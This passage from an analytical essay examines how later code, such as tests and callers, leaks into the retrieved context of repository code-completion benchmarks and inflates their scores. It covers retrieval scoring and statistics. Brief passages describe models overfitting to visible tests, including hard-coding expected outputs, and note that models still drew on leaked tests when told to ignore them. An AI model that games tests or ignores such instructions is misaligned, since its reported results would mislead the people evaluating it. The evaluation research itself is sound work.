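Even then, the order of the results for longer sequences would still be unknown. A function could list partitions by their number of cuts, or it could count in binary with one digit for each possible cut. For three elements, both methods give the same order. For "abcd", the fourth partition is "abc" and "d" by the first method but "a", "b" and "cd" by the second, so one assertion on four elements would distinguish them.

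Given an empty list, the function could reasonably return no partitions, one partition with no pieces, or one partition containing an empty piece. A model can only guess which the developers chose unless a test or the docstring covers this case.

Together, these four assertions would leave little doubt about the rule, but they would not show what the function does with invalid input, such as a number, or how efficiently it runs. A sequence of 30 elements has more than 500 million partitions, so it matters whether the function produces them one at a time or stores them all first. A test that collects the results into a list before comparing them can't detect the difference.

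### Clues outside the assertions

A test's name alone can be a clue. In REPOCOD's example, the name `test_order` would have indicated to the model that the order of the partitions mattered.

Test files also contain fixtures, which are objects or data that several tests share. For example, a fixture that builds a sample configuration shows which fields a real one has. Parametrised tests run the same code on a list of inputs and expected outputs, and that list amounts to a table of the function's behaviour.

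Tests for errors can reveal behaviour that nobody would guess, such as seaborn's `color_palette` rejecting "jet". Such tests may be especially useful because models often neglect bad input. When Liang and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's failures on REPOCOD, they found that insufficient checking and handling of inputs was one of the two main causes.

Sometimes a test's input reveals more than its expected output. *TENET* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The target function, `log_loss`, measures how far predicted probabilities are from the true classes. Its docstring describes the probabilities as a table with one column per class, so a model assumed that there would always be at least two columns. But when there are only two classes, scikit-learn also accepts a single column with the probability of one of them. The test `test_log_loss_1_prob_finite`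 checks only that the result is finite, but it passes a table with one column, which reveals that the function must handle this case.

The same test also requires the function to keep probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1. One of its rows assigns a probability of 1 to the wrong class, which makes the standard formula take the logarithm of zero and return infinity. The corrected code in Hu and colleagues' illustration handles the single column but not this row, so it would fail the test printed beside it, although the illustration may just omit a line.

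### Learning the rule or fitting the cases

A model can use a visible test to learn the function's input types and output format. It can also infer the general rule, as a reader of the four `partitions` assertions could. Or it can write code that works only for the listed cases. In the extreme case, `partitions` could return a stored list whenever its input is [1, 1, 1].

If the visible tests are also the only scoring tests, a correct function and one that looks up the expected outputs in a stored list both pass. Pass@1 counts them equally, so it can't show whether the model inferred the rule. Only inputs the model has not seen can distinguish them. *Tests as Prompt* (2025) introduces a benchmark that deliberately uses tests as both the task description and the scorer.

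Code that fits the visible cases too closely is often less crude than a stored answer. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studies models that fix reported problems in real projects. In one Django task, the model had to display stored data as JSON and could see only one generated test, which used the value {"foo": "bar"}. Its code was fairly general and converted any valid value correctly. But for data that JSON can't represent, the code displayed the placeholder for an empty field, while the developers' hidden test required the data in its ordinary Python form.

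Ahmed and colleagues measured how often fixes that pass a generated test still fail the hidden tests. When a model's first fix failed a generated test, they showed the model the test and let it revise the fix. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 22 revised fixes that passed, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 13 of 22 failed. For Claude, only two problems went from solved to unsolved during revision, so most of the 14 fixes were already wrong before the model had the test. Even among fixes that passed a generated test without revision, 21.8% of Claude's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. Some of the generated tests were probably too weak to detect a bad fix.

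Developers' tests seem to reveal more about the withheld function. In *Test-Driven Development for Code Generation*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo the existing tests for short exercises from two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, then scored its answers with a much larger set that included tests it had not seen. Supplying the existing tests raised the share of solved problems from 69.7% to 82.5% on MBPP and from 78.7% to 87.8% on HumanEval. The gains were slightly smaller, at 12.0 and 8.5 points, when they scored with the supplied tests alone. This is good evidence that the model was not merely fitting those tests.

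The gains are hard to apply to repository benchmarks for two reasons. Mathews and Nagappan supplied tests only for problems that the model had failed without them, so they could not have detected any harm from the tests. In some MBPP problems, the model's logic was already right and it needed the tests only to correct the function's signature, which repository benchmarks normally supply.

### How much visible tests help

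Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) report larger gains in *Artificial or Just Artful?* They gave five models 148 difficult tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical Python exercises, with about six tests per task. With only a short description, the models' pass@1 ranged from 15.5% to 24.4%. When the prompt included every test used for scoring, it ranged from 37.2% to 54.7%. The second range includes runs with an explicit instruction not to use the tests, so telling a model to ignore leaked tests is a poor safeguard.

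Because the models could see every test used for scoring, these figures may include answers that work only for those tests. In another condition, Ben Sghaier and colleagues showed the models about half of the tests and hid the rest. The gain shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that seeing some tests also helped the models pass the hidden ones.

Showing a model the scoring tests does not always help much. When Ahmed and colleagues let Claude revise its fixes using the real scoring tests, it resolved 243 of 449 problems instead of 229. Some fixes that passed those tests broke other parts of the project.

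In the most relevant experiment for code completion, Hu and colleagues ran the coding agent TENET on REPOCOD, using DeepSeek-V3 as the model. TENET searches the repository, writes the target function, runs selected tests and revises the function if any fail. Hu and colleagues supplied up to three tests at different stages to separate the value of reading tests from the value of running them.

| When the agent had the tests | Pass@1 (%) |
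|---|---|
| never | 29.90 |
| only before writing the function | 36.93 |
| only afterwards, to check and revise it | 42.65 |
| throughout | 49.18 |

The second row comes closest to future context leakage, because a retriever adds text to the prompt without running anything. Reading the tests raised pass@1 by 7 points. Most of this gain can't come from fitting only the visible cases, since REPOCOD tasks have 68 test functions on average and an answer has to pass all the relevant ones. But hidden tests that resemble the visible ones are a weaker check than independent tests.

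The 7 points may also understate how much tests help. The agent had a tool that looks up uses of the target function, and Hu and colleagues do not describe removing the test files from the repository when they withheld the tests. So the agent may have found some tests or other callers on its own in the "never" condition.

The larger gains in the last two rows come from both the information in the tests and the chance to check and revise. Yu and colleagues show that an agent can do well without RepoEval's developer-written tests. Their agent writes its own tests before writing the function, then revises both. With GPT-5-mini it solved 78.2% of tasks, compared with 61.3% for a general-purpose coding agent using the same model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 90.8% and 84.2%. The agent could still read ordinary callers, so leakage from them may have contributed to these scores, but the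 developers' tests did not.

Hu and colleagues also varied how many tests the agent had throughout its work. The table gives pass@1 in percent for the whole benchmark and two of its projects.

| Maximum number of tests | All of REPOCOD | more-itertools | scikit-learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.71 | 56.98 | 22.61 |
| 3 | 49.18 | 70.93 | 46.18 |
| 5 | 48.57 | 80.23 | 43.95 |
| 10 | 44.29 | 76.74 | 35.35 |
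| all | 33.06 | 76.74 | 20.06 |

Going from one test to three raised scores considerably. As with `partitions`, several assertions determine more of a function's behavior than one does. The agent also stops revising once its selected tests pass, so a single test can let it stop too early. Beyond five tests, scores fell, which Hu and colleagues attribute to redundant and distracting material. The decline was steep in scikit-learn but slight in more-itertools, perhaps because more-itertools has small functions with short tests. Including an entire test file in the prompt could therefore help a model less than including a few well-chosen tests.

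The choice of tests mattered about as much as the number. Hu and colleagues ran the tests to see which functions called the target directly, then picked tests that reached it through different callers. The agent scored the 49.18% in the table with three tests chosen this way. With three random tests it scored 32.86%, only 3 points more than with no tests, even though it could run them and revise its code.

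These experiments measure how much tests can help when researchers supply them on purpose, not how often a retriever returns them by accident. A retriever usually selects text that resembles its query, so it may return three informative tests, several near-identical ones or none.

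## Why retrieval systems find the leaked code

A retriever ranks repository code by how closely it matches a query, and the query for a withheld function normally includes the function's name. Callers and tests use that name, so they match at least one word of the query. Whether they reach the prompt depends on how the retriever splits the repository into chunks and how much weight it gives to that word.

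### Chunks, queries and scores

The retriever first cuts the repository into chunks, which are the pieces it can return. REPOCOD's chunks are whole functions. Import lines and export lists usually sit outside any function, so a search over function definitions can't return them. RepoCoder uses overlapping windows, so most lines appear in five chunks. Ma and colleagues divide files into 50-line chunks, each of which can contain an import line, a caller and several short tests.

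Next, the retriever forms a query. REPOCOD uses only the signature and docstring, while RepoCoder uses the 50 lines before the gap, which usually include both. The retriever then scores the chunks against the query and adds the highest-scoring ones to the prompt until it reaches a limit. RepoCoder puts the best match last, next to the unfinished code.

In RepoCoder's main experiments, Zhang and colleagues score chunks with the Jaccard index:

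$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of distinct tokens in the query and $B$ is the set in the chunk. The numerator counts the tokens in both sets, and the denominator counts the tokens in either. The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no tokens. Every token counts equally, so sharing `register_lookup` raises the score no more than sharing `self`.

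BM25 gives rare words more weight. In a common version, the score of chunk $c$ for query $q$ is

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q, c) = \sum_{t \in q} \mathrm{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,c)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,c) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|c|}{\bar{L}}\right)}$$

$$\mathrm{IDF}(t) = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5}\right)$$

- $t$ is a word in the query, and $f(t,c)$ is the number of times it occurs in the chunk.
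- $|c|$ is the chunk's length in words, and $\bar{L}$ is the average length of all chunks.
- $k_1$ controls how much repetition adds, and is often about 1.5.
- $b$ controls how strongly the formula penalises long chunks, and is often 0.75.
- $N$ is the number of chunks, and $n_t$ is the number that contain $t$.
- IDF, the inverse document frequency, is high for words found in few chunks.

Suppose a repository has 1,000 chunks and the target's name appears in 4 of them. Its IDF is $\ln(1 + 996.5/4.5)$, or about 5.4. A word found in 400 chunks has an IDF of about 0.9. In a chunk of average length, a word that occurs once adds its IDF to the score, so one mention of the name adds about six times as much as one mention of the common word. With $k_1 = 1.5$, repetition can multiply a word's IDF by at most 2.5, so the common word never adds more than about 2.3, however often it appears, compared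 with 5.4 for a single mention of the name.

Jaccard and BM25 can therefore rank the same chunks differently. For example, a query might have 60 different tokens and two chunks might have 80 each. The first chunk calls the target and shares 15 tokens with the query, including the target's name. The second never mentions the target but shares 16. Jaccard ranks the second chunk higher, with a score of 16/124 = 0.129 against 15/125 = 0.120 for the first. If each shared token occurs once and all of them except the name are as common as the word above, BM25 ranks the first chunk higher, with a score of about 18.2 against 14.7 for the second.

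BM25 also favours short chunks. With the usual settings, a single mention of a search term counts about 29% more in a chunk of half the average length. This can move tests up the search results when each chunk is a whole function, since many tests are only a few lines long.

### Why the name leads to later code

Searching an ordinary project for a function's name finds both its definition and its uses. In a benchmark snapshot, the definition has lost its body, and if the name is distinctive, most other chunks that contain it use the function. Searching for this name, the rarest word in the query, therefore mainly finds code that was normally written after the function.

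The functions that the target calls are harder to find. Their names appear in the missing body, and their own code need not mention the target. On REPOCOD, BM25 retrieved only 12% of the functions that the reference solutions call, and a search based on meaning retrieved 15%. Ma and colleagues give an example from seaborn, where the method `tick` calls a helper named `_parse_for_log_params`. BM25 missed the helper, whose name and docstring have little in common with those of `tick`.

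The function's name carries less weight if the search system splits identifiers into parts. Suppose it splits `register_lookup` into "register" and "lookup", and each word appears in 100 of the 1,000 chunks, giving each an IDF of about 2.3. A chunk that calls the function still scores about 4.6 for the pair, but so does any other chunk that contains both words, including the one with `register_instance_lookup`. Splitting makes references to the target stand out less, but helps the retriever find similar code. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues specify how their BM25 search handles identifiers.

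Some names are common even when the system keeps them whole. Many classes in scikit-learn have a method called `fit`, so the word does little to identify which one a chunk uses. In Liang and colleagues' sample prompt for `KMeans.fit`, BM25 returned methods of related classes, including another `fit`, and the printed context includes no tests.

A long docstring can also outweigh the name. REPOCOD's task descriptions average 461 tokens, and those from the charting library plotly average 1,590. Two docstring words that each appear in 40 of 1,000 chunks together add about 6.4 to a chunk's score, more than a single mention of the name adds in the earlier example. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the query is the last 50 non-empty lines of the target prompt. If the docstring is longer than that, the query loses the signature and includes the name only if the docstring repeats it.

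One of their examples suggests that rare names don't always determine what is retrieved. The docstring of `classify_unique`, a function in more-itertools, refers to `unique_everseen` and `unique_justseen`, but BM25 retrieved neither definition. The system may have split the names, or other chunks that mention them may have filled the available places.

### Other ways to search

Embedding-based retrieval, also called dense retrieval, doesn't need shared words. A model converts the query and each chunk into vectors, $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. The retriever ranks chunks by cosine similarity, $\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{c} / (\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert \lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert)$, which is highest when the vectors point in the same direction. A test for `partitions` covers the same subject as the function's docstring, so it can rank highly even if the name gets no special weight. But embeddings don't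 clearly find better context overall. Zhang and colleagues found that the embedding model UniXcoder worked about as well as Jaccard in RepoCoder.

RepoCoder's second search adds part of the model's first draft to the query. For function bodies, the new query combines the last 40 lines before the gap with the first ten lines of the draft. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a call to COLMAP, a tool for reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs. The model's first draft of the call has plausible but incorrect inputs. That draft helps the retriever find the signature of the required function, and the model then corrects the call.

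With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share of function bodies that passed was 23.3% without retrieval, 38.3% after one search and 42.6% after two. Searching with the first lines of the real function instead of a draft also gave 42.6%. A draft contains implementation details that the docstring may lack, so it should be especially good for finding similar code. For example, a draft of `register_lookup` that checks for a missing name would share that check with `register_instance_lookup`. But the draft would match an older function with the same check equally well, so the gain from the second search doesn't measure leakage.

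RepoMap, from the coding assistant Aider, lists the classes, functions and variables in the files that the target file imports, but leaves out the code inside the functions. A caller's file normally imports the target file rather than being imported by it, so RepoMap tends to miss callers. If the two files import each other, the map may include the caller, but it shows only the caller's signature and not the call. This protects against leakage but also omits legitimate examples.

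Agents can run their own searches. In *Better Call Grep*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind CARET) had a model write about ten search commands from the code before the gap. The commands are fast because they look for exact text and need no index. In one Java project of 754,000 lines, the search took 1.45 seconds, while two other retrieval methods took more than 50. In another project, the missing code had to draw a card, and searching for "Deck" returned both the class definition and code that creates a deck. Searching for a withheld function's name would similarly return its uses without its body. Wang and colleagues also found that searches for common names such as "init" return a lot of irrelevant code.

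A retrieval agent can read the files it finds and follow up on clues. Ma and colleagues tell theirs that it can supply tests showing how code is used. In their main experiments, they first remove the target function and its callers, but on an ordinary repository snapshot the same instruction could lead an agent directly to the target's tests.

Their oracle agent, which searches an ordinary snapshot and can also see the real function, did find such tests. One target, `make_decorator` from more-itertools, passes a function's result to a second function. The `result_index` argument of `make_decorator` sets the result's position among the second function's arguments. The agent found tests that use positions 0 and 1 and explained the difference to the completion model. When given RepoMap's list of signatures instead, the model ignored `result_index`. Because the agent had seen the answer, this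 example doesn't show how often an ordinary agent would find the right tests.

InlineCoder, the system in *In Line with Context*, parses the repository to find every call to the target function, drafts the function, and replaces each call with the draft. For example, it would replace the call `save(y)` with the draft of `save`, changing the parameter `x` to `y`. InlineCoder excludes the target itself when it searches for callees, "to prevent data leakage", but it deliberately uses the callers.

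### What RepoCoder's usage examples show

Zhang and colleagues tested how much examples of a function's use can help a model complete code. In each task, the model had to complete a call to one of the project's own functions or classes. The researchers used a code-analysis tool to find other files that call the same function or class, then gave the model the examples most similar to the unfinished code. They could do this for 1,046 of the 1,600 tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The share of exact matches rose from 34.42% without retrieval to 55.54% with the examples.

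Ordinary retrieval did almost as well. One Jaccard search reached 53.63% and found 86% of the usage examples, and a second search reached 55.07% and found 90%. The retriever had no list of calls, and the name to search for was often part of the missing text. In a function-body task, the signature includes the target's name, which should make its callers easier to find, although Jaccard gives that name no extra weight.

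The experiment shows that usage examples are valuable and that a simple retriever can find them. It doesn't show that the examples were written after the missing calls, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their dates. The function already existed when a developer wrote the missing call, so other code may have been calling it for months, and those earlier calls would be legitimate context.

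The task also differs from rewriting a function. Existing calls to `save` show fairly directly how to write another call, but they give only indirect evidence of what the body of `save` should do. The 21-point gain therefore can't be used to estimate how much leaked callers help with function bodies.

### Retrieved code against true callees in REPOCOD

Liang and colleagues compared several kinds of context on REPOCOD. The table gives pass@1 in percent, and its last column covers only the 498 tasks whose reference solutions use code from other files.

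| Context | GPT-4o-mini, all tasks | GPT-4o, all tasks | GPT-4o, tasks using other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| signature and docstring only | 6.2 | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| BM25 | 15.1 | 27.3 | 18.7 |
| embedding search | 15.0 | 27.0 | 12.9 |
| embedding search with the reference solution in the query | 15.8 | 28.6 | 16.3 |
| the rest of the target's file | 18.7 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| true callees and 1,024 tokens of preceding code | 16.5 | 22.8 | 12.2 |

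GPT-4o did better when given BM25's results than when given the functions that the reference solution calls. The gap was widest in tasks that use other files, where those functions should matter most.

Leakage could explain part of this. Liang and colleagues say they searched all functions in the repositories and don't mention excluding tests. Taken literally, this includes test functions, so BM25 could have returned tests and callers, which the callee setting did not search for. But their two sample prompts show only related functions from the library itself, and they don't report how often the search returned a test.

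Another explanation is that similar code can show a project's conventions and the overall shape of a solution, whereas a callee may show only one step. Liang and colleagues conclude that good context needs both the target's dependencies and code similar to the task description. The callee setting also gives the model only the preceding code in the 305 tasks whose solutions use nothing else from the project. GPT-4o solved 35.1% of those tasks in that setting, compared with 39.3% with BM25.

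Liang and colleagues' other results confirm that something besides callees helped. In 675 tasks, the solution depends on other project code. BM25 retrieved none of those dependencies in 492 of these tasks, but GPT-4o still solved 20.3% of the 492, or about 100. With only the signature and docstring, it solved about 39 of all 675. So in about 60 tasks or more, the useful context was probably something other than a callee, possibly a test, a caller or similar code of any age.

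BM25's advantage over callees does not hold across models. GPT-4o-mini scores 15.1% with BM25 and 16.5% with callees. That difference is about 14 tasks out of 980, and each model gave one answer per task, so it could be due to chance. The smaller model may also be worse at using indirect clues or ignoring irrelevant code.

### When BM25 misses the callers

The chunks that BM25 retrieved for Seaborn's `Continuous.label` method are evidence that BM25 does not reliably find leaked code. Ma and colleagues print two of the twelve chunks, and neither one tests or calls the method. One, from `categorical.py`, describes chart options such as line width and logarithmic scales. The other, from `plot.py`, contains general methods for setting a chart's scales and limits.

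The query's wording probably explains this choice. "Label" is a common word in a charting library, and the method's long docstring uses words such as "formatter", "scale", "tick" and "log". The chunk from `categorical.py` contains all four, at least as parts of longer names. In this task, general plotting vocabulary seems to have mattered more than the method's name.

Ma and colleagues say they observed retrieval methods reaching leaked code such as test cases, but they don't report how often. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine tasks in which only one of two methods, BM25 or an early version of the oracle agent, led to a correct answer. Claude rated BM25's context as helpful in only 21.6% of these tasks. That figure probably understates how often BM25 helps in general, because the oracle agent usually performed better, so BM25 had likely failed on most of these tasks. Claude also knew which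 method had succeeded, which may have influenced its ratings.

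## How much the measured scores rise

Researchers measure leakage directly by running the same tasks twice, once with the later code in the repository (the leaky score) and once without it (the clean score). Two studies have done this and found that leakage raised scores by quite different amounts.

### The latest repository against the earlier one

In *HumanEvo*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) had seven models write the same 400 functions, 200 in Python and 200 in Java. For the leaky score, the models received context from the latest version of each project. For the clean score, they received it from the project as it stood just before its developers added the function.

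In the main experiment, a retriever cut each repository into pieces and ranked them by Jaccard similarity to the target's docstring. The prompt could hold 4,096 tokens. The table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over three runs. The "Rise" columns show how much higher the leaky score is, as a percentage of the clean score.

| Model | Python, leaky | Python, clean | Rise | Java, leaky | Java, clean | Rise |
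|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 29.0 | 22.0 | 32 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 42 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 30.5 | 23.0 | 33 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 36 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 31.5 | 24.0 | 31 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 45 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 30.0 | 23.0 | 30 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 44 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 31.0 | 25.0 | 24 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 32.5 | 25.5 | 27 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 38 |
| GPT-4 | 34.5 | 26.5 | 30 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 41 |

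In Python, the later code raised every model's score by 6 to 8 points. In Java, it raised the weakest model's score by 2.5 points and the strongest model's by 6. The ranking hardly changed. In Java, the models keep the same order with or without the later code. In Python, only CodeLlama-34B and DeepSeekCoder-33B swap places, with CodeLlama-34B half a point ahead on the leaky score and a point behind on the clean one. A leaky benchmark could therefore still show which of these models is better while overstating how well each would do in a real project.

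Zheng and colleagues summarise their results as inflation of 10.0% to 61.1%. Those percentages are falls measured from the leaky score. If $L$ is the leaky score and $C$ the clean one, they report $f = (L - C)/L$. Inflation more naturally means the rise over the clean score, which is

$$\frac{L - C}{C} = \frac{f}{1 - f}.$$

GPT-4's leaky score in Python is 8 points above its clean score, a difference of 23.2% of the leaky score but about 30% of the clean one. The choice of base matters far more at the top of the range. DeepSeekCoder-6.7B's Java score fell by 61.1% to a clean score of 7.0%, so its leaky score must have been 18.0%. Measured from the clean score, this is a rise of 157%. At the bottom of the range, a fall of 10.0%, from 30.0% to 27.0%, is a rise of 11.1% when measured from the clean score. The differences in points are 11 and 3, which look less dramatic than either set of percentages.

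### What produced the rise

Both extremes come from a second experiment, in which no retriever ranked the code. The models received the target's own file, either alone or with files it imports, files from the same folder or files with similar names. The clean score was lower in all these comparisons too.

Leaky scores were higher even when the context came only from the target's own file, by an average of about 5 points in Python and 8 in Java. GPT-4 rose from 27.0% to 34.5% in Python and from 13.5% to 22.0% in Java. Separate test files and callers in other files can't have affected these results, so much of the useful later code was evidently in the same file as the target. It could have been a caller, a newer version of a neighbouring function, or a near-copy like `register_instance_lookup` in Django.

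The retriever's query also makes similar code a likely source of the gain in the main experiment. The query was the docstring, which annotators had rewritten for the benchmark, without the signature. Unless the docstring mentioned the target's name, a call to the target had no advantage in the search.

When Zheng and colleagues replaced detailed docstrings with brief ones, the average rise in score barely changed, from 7.1 to 7.0 points in Python and from 4.1 to 3.8 in Java. Callers and tests should help more when the description is vague, but the shorter docstring was also a shorter search query. The retriever may therefore have found less useful code, which could have cancelled out any greater need for it.

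Zheng and colleagues also divided the tasks by whether the target function depends on other members of its own class or on project code outside it. Without the later code, the models' scores fell by about 14% on average for the first group and 30.9% for the second. GPT-4's Python score fell from 37.7% to 32.9% in the first group and from 32.0% to 23.3% in the second. Zheng and colleagues explain that functions in the second group need code scattered over many files, and that a project's later versions contain more of it.

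Some of that larger fall may not be due to leakage. Going back to the previous commit also removes any helpers added in the same commit as the function, and this would mainly affect functions that depend on code elsewhere in the project.

A third group of functions uses only built-in features and standard libraries. Zheng and colleagues don't report its results separately, but subtracting the other two groups from the totals suggests that GPT-4's score on it fell by roughly 30% in both languages, about as much as for functions that depend on code outside their class. Later code can't have supplied missing dependencies to the third group, which has none, so it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by showing similar logic or the expected output. The estimate rests on only three to five tasks per language, so the pattern may not hold in a larger sample.

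### More later code, more help

If the rise comes from code added after the target, it should grow as a project ages. Zheng and colleagues tested this by running the same tasks with context from successive versions of the project. They started with the version just before the target's commit and moved forward one minor version at a time, for example from 1.2 to 1.3. All the models' scores rose further above the clean score as the versions became newer.

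This result also helps to rule out the possibility that the target's own body was left in the later versions. Zheng and colleagues don't explicitly say that they deleted it. If it had remained, models could have copied the answer, and the rise would reflect a faulty benchmark rather than future context. But the body would already be present in the first version after the commit, so scores would jump there and grow little afterward. The leaky scores are also low for models that could copy the answer, with GPT-4 failing almost two-thirds of the Python tasks and four-fifths of the Java ones. A leftover body in some of the tasks remains possible, because a long file might not fit into the prompt.

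The rise in scores depends on the age of the withheld functions, so no single figure applies to every benchmark. HumanEvo's functions come from changes made as early as 2014 in Java and 2015 in Python, so some had years of later code around them. RepoEval uses a snapshot of tracr from when the project had been public for at most two months. The kind of leakage HumanEvo measures should be smaller there, although tests and callers can appear within days of the function they use.

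### How SpecAgent works

The second measurement comes from Ma and colleagues, who were mainly interested in speed. A programmer who pauses while typing expects a suggestion almost at once, which leaves little time to search a repository. Their system, SpecAgent, therefore searches in the background, before the programmer starts the next function.

Two agents prepare the material, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the main experiments:

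- The retriever agent reads the file, follows its imports and looks for helpers, usage examples and coding conventions elsewhere in the repository.
- The forecaster agent guesses which function the programmer will add next and writes several complete versions of it.

Each returns up to 12 blocks of text. SpecAgent combines three of the forecasts with nine of the retrieved blocks. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B, then writes the function using these blocks, the signature, the docstring and the code on either side of the gap. The preparation takes about 50 seconds per file, but the programmer doesn't have to wait for it.

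The forecasts are often wrong. For seaborn's `label` method, which sets the text on a chart's scale, the forecaster proposed a function called `_default_spacer`. On average, though, the forecasts help a great deal. With only retrieved blocks, Qwen3-8B solved 20.92% of REPOCOD's 980 tasks. Replacing one of the 12 blocks with a forecast raised this to 27.76%. A correct forecast is in effect a draft by a stronger model, which the smaller model can copy or adapt.

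Leakage could help both agents, especially the forecaster, because a leftover call or import can reveal which function is missing. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the agent decided that the missing function was `_make_log_transforms`, wrote it out and described the places that call it. The target was a different function, but the example shows how the agent uses calls as clues.

Ma and colleagues used their oracle agent, which can read the real function, to estimate how much the scores could rise with better context. When given the blocks that remained after copied answers were filtered out, the two Qwen models solved 40.20% and 40.10% of the tasks.

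An agent that has read the answer can choose the right helpers even in a repository with no later code, so the oracle's lead over SpecAgent doesn't measure leakage. The oracle's score isn't a firm ceiling either. When Ma and colleagues ran the oracle on Qwen3-Coder instead of Claude, Qwen3-8B solved only 27.04% of the tasks, slightly less than with the ordinary Claude-based SpecAgent. The filter was also imperfect, because the three blocks printed for `label` all come from the target's own file, which the instructions forbid. Two of them are the `label` methods of neighbouring classes, which are close models for the answer.

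### SpecAgent on cleaned and leaky repositories

Ma and colleagues got their main results by running SpecAgent on copies of REPOCOD's repositories from which another agent had removed the target function and the code that refers to it. They then ran SpecAgent on the leaky repositories, and later repeated both runs with Qwen3-Coder in place of Claude. The table's last column gives the gap in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance.

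| Agent's model | Completion model | Clean pass@1 (%) | Leaky pass@1 (%) | Extra tasks solved | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-8B | 27.86 | 30.92 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.96 | 34.29 | 62 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-8B | 20.20 | 24.08 | 38 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.69 | 27.14 | 24 | 1.2 |

The leaky score is higher than the clean score in all four rows, by 2.5 to 6.3 points, or 10% to 23% of the clean score. The larger completion model gained more when Claude prepared the context but less when Qwen3-Coder did, so there is no sign that leakage consistently favours larger models.

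Ma and colleagues report no error estimates. The standard errors in the table treat the two runs as separate samples of $n = 980$ tasks with pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

This comes to about 2 points in each row. If leakage had no effect, a gap of two standard errors or more would still occur about one time in 20. By that standard, the gaps in the first and last rows could easily be due to chance, the third is borderline, and the second is hard to dismiss as chance.

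The formula is probably too cautious, however, because both runs used the same tasks. A task that is easy in one run is usually easy in the other, so what matters is how many tasks changed from failure to success and how many changed the other way. Call these numbers $b$ and $c$. The standard error of the gap is then

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

In the first row, 30 more tasks improved than got worse ($b - c = 30$), but Ma and colleagues don't give $b$ and $c$ separately. If 65 tasks improved and 35 got worse, the gap would be about 3 standard errors. If 115 improved and 85 got worse, it would be about 2. Publishing the results for each task would let readers calculate the standard error.

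In HumanEvo, GPT-4's 8-point gap in Python is only about 1.7 standard errors by the first formula, because there are just 200 tasks. But hardly any tasks went from solved to unsolved when the later code was available, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap.

The four rows are not independent. Both completion models appear to have received the same stored blocks from a given agent, so unusually good or bad blocks would affect two rows at once. Repeated runs could also differ noticeably. Ma and colleagues report a clean score of 20.20% for Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-Coder as the agent, but a separate test with what looks like the same setup, three forecasts and nine retrieved blocks, gives 21.63%. Using the second figure would reduce the gap in the third row from 3.9 points to 2.5. The gaps all run in the same direction, so some effect is likely, but its size is uncertain.

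### Did the agent also know the signature?

The agents' instructions may have changed between the two runs, along with the repository. In the clean run, the instructions contain the target's file after the removal and don't say which function is missing. Ma and colleagues describe the leaky run as using "the same inference-time setup as baselines". In that setup, a method uses the target's signature and docstring to search for context. They don't print the instructions for the leaky run, so it is unclear whether the agents also received the signature and docstring.

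If the forecaster was given the function's name, inputs and purpose, part of the gap has nothing to do with later code. The forecaster could write three drafts of the right function without having to infer what the programmer wanted. This help is legitimate, because a programmer who asks for the body of a function has already written its signature, so the gap would overstate leakage.

The gap is modest, which is a slight reason to doubt that the agents had the full description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a stronger programmer than Qwen3-8B, so three of its drafts of exactly the right function should raise the score by more than 3 points. A third run that gave the agents the signature and docstring but kept the repository clean would separate the two effects. Ma and colleagues report no such run.

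### Ordinary retrieval gained little

Ma and colleagues ran the simpler retrieval methods only on the leaky repositories and warned that the resulting scores were probably too high. The table shows that these methods added little to the score the model achieved with just the signature, the docstring and the rest of the target's file. UniXcoder and CodeSage are embedding models. All figures are pass@1 in percent.

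| Context from other files | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16.22 | 18.37 |
| BM25 | 17.55 | 18.88 |
| embedding search (UniXcoder) | 16.22 | 18.78 |
| embedding search (CodeSage) | 15.41 | 16.94 |
| RepoMap | 16.73 | 17.45 |
| BM25 and RepoMap | 17.65 | 18.16 |

BM25 raised the score by 1.3 points (13 tasks) with one model and 0.5 points (5 tasks) with the other. Embedding search raised it little or not at all, and CodeSage's results lowered both scores. These differences include everything that retrieval contributed, whether legitimate or leaked, so they don't show that leakage inflated these baselines much. Large inflation would be possible only if leaked code helped with many tasks while other retrieved code did nearly as much harm. Running BM25 on the cleaned repositories would test this, but Ma and colleagues did not do so.

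Adding BM25's results to SpecAgent's blocks lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 27.86% to 25.10%. BM25 presumably retrieved these results from the leaky repositories, as it did its other results. Any tests or callers among them did not help enough to offset the irrelevant code retrieved with them.

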